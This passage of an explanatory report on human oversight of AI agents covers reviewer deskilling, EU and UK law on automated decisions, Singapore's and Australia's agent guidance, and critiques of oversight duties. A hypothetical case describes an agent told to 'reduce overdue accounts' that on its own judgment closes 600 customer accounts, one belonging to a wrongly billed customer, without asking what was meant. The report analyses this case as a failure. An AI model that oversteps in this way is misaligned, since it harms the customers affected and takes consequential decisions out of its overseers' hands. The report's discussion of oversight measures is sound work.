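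The analysis has other limits. Runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways that also made them safer. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were from one company, and a Claude model also judged the records. The researchers treat the single agent's choice as correct because it saw the whole problem, but a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree.

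They also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims, such as evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command wrote proposals that scored better on ethics than a single agent's. A safety lead still can't supply facts that no agent has, such as a legal hold that nobody recorded.

### Whether reviewers keep the skill to judge

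People who review AI-produced work usually learned to judge it by doing that work themselves. Automating the work takes away that practice, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial plant operators. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and taking over when something has gone wrong requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned by running it by hand, experience their successors will not have.

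In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. After they had got used to it, the figure was 22.4 per cent for the colonoscopies they did without it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also didn't measure how well doctors judged the AI's suggestions.

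The evidence for office work is weaker. Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, reports research suggesting that managers who rely heavily on AI could lose the first-hand experience they need to make sound decisions. He and colleagues cite a paper on how long-term reliance on AI can erode developers' ability to check its output, but that paper offers a conceptual framework. They also cite evidence that this ability is concentrated among experienced developers, who mostly learned to program without AI. If learning without AI is why they are better at checking its output, companies may not notice a loss of skill until those developers retire.

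Reviewing is also practice. Someone who reads AI-written code every day may become good at spotting the mistakes AI tends to make, a skill that writing code by hand would not teach. But they have to read the code and later find out which of their judgements were wrong. At the company He and colleagues studied, a growing share of changes went through without any human comment. Engineers also use reviews to learn from each other how the rest of the system works, and they have fewer chances to learn this way when an AI tool reads the code instead.

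A company could maintain these skills by having reviewers do some of the work themselves, as airlines have pilots practise in simulators. If a reviewer did one job in 20 by hand before looking at the agent's version, comparing the two would also show whether the reviewer and the agent still disagree, and who was right. This would cost 5 per cent of the savings from automating the jobs. It would do more to preserve the skill of judging a budget or a program than to preserve local knowledge, since an analyst who handles one customer account in 20 is unlikely to hear about a lawsuit over one of the others.

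## Laws that require human oversight

Most of the approvals and reviews described so far were voluntary, so a company could drop them once they slowed it down. Laws limit that choice for some uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and data protection law in the EU and the UK already restricts making important decisions about people without human involvement. These rules mainly cover what a system produces or decides, with much less about working out what the requester wanted.

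### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page (text current to 27 July 2026). The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

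Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The software must enable the recruiter who oversees it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its rankings correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse a result
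- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the employer must give this job to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The rule on automation bias is fairly weak. The recruiter only has to be able to stay aware of the bias, which a page of training material might achieve, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of bad rankings the recruiter must catch. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

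### Which systems it covers, and from when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and the EU adopted one in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. It will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

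Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that buys a ranking tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The same regulation also softened a general duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to support their learning.

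Most office agents will fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the Act classifies systems by their use, not by how independently they act. Deleting old customer accounts isn't on its list of high-risk uses, even if the deletion destroys evidence in a lawsuit.

### Decisions that no person takes part in

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers personal data in any industry. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

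An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and somebody else act on it. The European Court of Justice considered this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, since the lender might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had made no decision.

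The ruling also means that if one AI agent in a chain scores customers and another acts on the scores, a company can't safely assume that only the last step counts as an automated decision. Adding a person at the end may not help either, if that person nearly always follows the score.

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. British organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

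### When a signature counts as involvement

Under the new UK law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that involvement is meaningful only if the person reviews the decision before it takes effect, considers the data behind it and has the authority to change it. The person also needs enough training to understand the system's limits.

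Typing in the data doesn't meet this test, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before any particular decision. Spot checks don't meet it for the cases that nobody checks. A human resources manager who reads an employee's clocking-in records and then decides to issue a warning does meet it, even though software flagged the lateness.

The ICO warned in 2019 that a "rubber-stamped" decision remains automated, but employers still seem to get this wrong. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports on the regulator's work with 30 employers, many of which were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it.

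As with approval prompts, a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers checked what they signed. The ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved. A useful record would include the reviewer's name, what they could see and how long they spent on the review.

### An agent told to "reduce overdue accounts"

Suppose the credit manager of a broadband company tells an agent to "reduce overdue accounts" before the end of the quarter. The agent could send reminders, offer instalments or look for payments credited to the wrong customer. Instead, it uses payment histories to pick the 600 customers least likely to pay, closes their accounts and passes the debts to a collection agency. This reduces the number of overdue accounts, but one of the customers is a translator who works from home and had withheld payment because the company charged her twice, and the agent didn't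 search the system containing her complaint.

The agent almost certainly made a decision about a person. The ICO counts a conclusion that a system reaches by evaluating personal information as a decision, and it lists access to essential services among the effects that can make a decision significant. Even if losing broadband is only a nuisance for most people, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify the people a decision would seriously affect. Data protection law wouldn't have covered the decision if the customer had been a limited company instead of a translator.

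The manager's vague wording makes it legally clearer that the agent made the decision. In the ICO's view, software doesn't make its own decision when it applies a simple rule that a person set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. If the manager had written "close every account more than 90 days overdue", the company could at least have argued that the manager had made the decision. With "reduce overdue accounts", the agent chose both the method and the customers. The translator would lose her connection either way, but she might have fewer rights under the precise instruction.

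Nobody provided the oversight the law requires. The manager wrote the request but saw none of the 600 cases before the agent closed them. In the UK, the company would therefore owe the translator the safeguards for automated decisions. In the EU, it would also need one of the three exceptions, and it might struggle to show that its contract with her required software to close her account without human review.

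The company could go back to having a person review every case. If a proper review takes six minutes, 600 cases take 60 hours. If the company lets the agent act and reviews only the complaints, and 5 per cent of customers complain, 30 reviews of half an hour each take 15 hours. The second option takes less staff time, and the UK's approach makes it lawful. But it leaves the customer to notice the mistake and contest it, perhaps without an internet connection, much as Robodebt left people to disprove their debts.

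The AI Act might not apply. If the agent's scoring amounted to assessing people's creditworthiness, the system would probably be high-risk, and from December 2027 the company would have to appoint a competent overseer. An agent that simply closed the oldest debts probably wouldn't be high-risk. It also wouldn't count as a safety component of the network, because the European Union excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency.

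Even if all these rules applied, none would clearly require anyone to ask the manager what "reduce" meant. A reviewer could check that all 600 customers owed money and were unlikely to pay, then approve every closure without asking whether the manager wanted any closures. Article 14 comes closest to covering the manager's request, because it lets the overseer decide not to use the system in a particular situation. An overseer could use that power to send a vague instruction back, but the Act doesn't require them to look at the instruction.

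### Official guidance written for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), updated from a first version published in January 2026. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages, and when an agent does something unusual for its job. It says requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For complex work, it suggests letting the person edit the agent's plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

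It also recommends prompting the agent to summarise its understanding of the task and ask the user for clarification before proceeding, which is close to an army backbrief. Reading "I will close 600 accounts" would probably have made the credit manager stop. But the framework also warns that prompt instructions, like this one, are less dependable than limits built into the surrounding software. A company could make the check more reliable by having the software block all account closures until the manager has confirmed the summary.

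*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a report by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid for the report and published it, but did not adopt it as policy. The report uses the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what someone meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while working. In its example, a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request as plain text, and a booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would see that those fields were empty and ask.

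A similar form could have fields for how to reduce overdue accounts and which customers to leave alone. It would help the translator only if its designers had included open complaints. Reid and colleagues also recommend logging how each agent interpreted what it received. Such logs wouldn't have prevented the closures, but they would let an investigator find where "reduce" became "close".

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | When a person gets involved | Does it cover the meaning of the request? |
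|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, applying from December 2027 at the earliest | While the system is in use | Only through the power not to use the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | In the decision, or when someone contests it | No |
| UK rules on automated decisions | In force, with guidance in draft | In the decision, or when someone contests it | No |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Before risky actions | Yes, the agent summarises the task and asks |
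| Australian report | Advice to organisations | According to risk | Yes, agents ask and log their interpretations |

Both documents also suggest ways to check the reviewers. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Reid and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which is to plant known errors in the queue. They would also cap each reviewer's workload and slow the agents down when the workload exceeds the cap.

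### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that laws like these can do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, while others require that officials be free to depart from its advice or that their involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell which is which. The policies therefore offer false reassurance. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the system at all.

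There is good evidence for the first step. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at the European Commission's own research centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The ALEX-3 experiment, in which managers missed about three in five planted errors, also supports this step.

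But people don't always defer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in a Pennsylvania county. A fault had made their software show some wrong risk scores, and the staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. They could compare the scores with what they had heard on the call and with the family's records. An official who sees only the score can't do that. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert, though this doesn't show that they followed either one wisely.

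The second step, about false reassurance, has been tested less. In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin asked people to rate descriptions of automated public decisions. Participants rated the decisions as more legitimate when a human was involved, even when the decisions were likely to contain serious errors. This supports Green, but the study measured survey participants' opinions, not whether agencies adopt worse systems because a person signs off on them.

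Defenders of the AI Act can reply that oversight is only one of its safeguards. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 describes oversight as a way to address risks that persist despite those requirements. A reviewer who catches a third of the remaining errors is worth having if the errors are serious enough. This reply is weaker for data protection law, where a person's involvement can determine whether the safeguards apply.

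Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public and its representatives approve it, so the oversight would be tested before the system goes into use. This process would be slow, and excessive for an agent that books meeting rooms. For an agent that can cut off customers, testing the oversight with planted mistakes would take a few days.

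### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, protecting the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions they had seldom practised for. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to the automation that had left the pilots poorly prepared to take over.

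An experiment on self-driving cars gives the idea some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge imaginary fatal crashes. When only the human or only the machine was at fault, participants blamed the one at fault. When the two shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. However, the participants read only short descriptions, and a court or an employer would have more information.

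Automation doesn't excuse the person overseeing it, either. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was streaming a television programme. American investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case shows how unevenly the consequences can fall, though it only partly fits Elish's description because the driver could have watched the road.

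A duty of oversight could create a crumple zone at the broadband company. If the company responded to the translator's complaint by having a clerk approve each closure, with 20 seconds per case, the clerk would get through 600 closures in 3 hours and 20 minutes and could be blamed for the next mistake. Article 14 and the ICO's test offer some protection against this because they call for an overseer with real authority and an understanding of the system. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access and roll back its actions. The clerk would need those powers, the six minutes and access to the complaints system before they could fairly be held responsible for a wrongly closed account.
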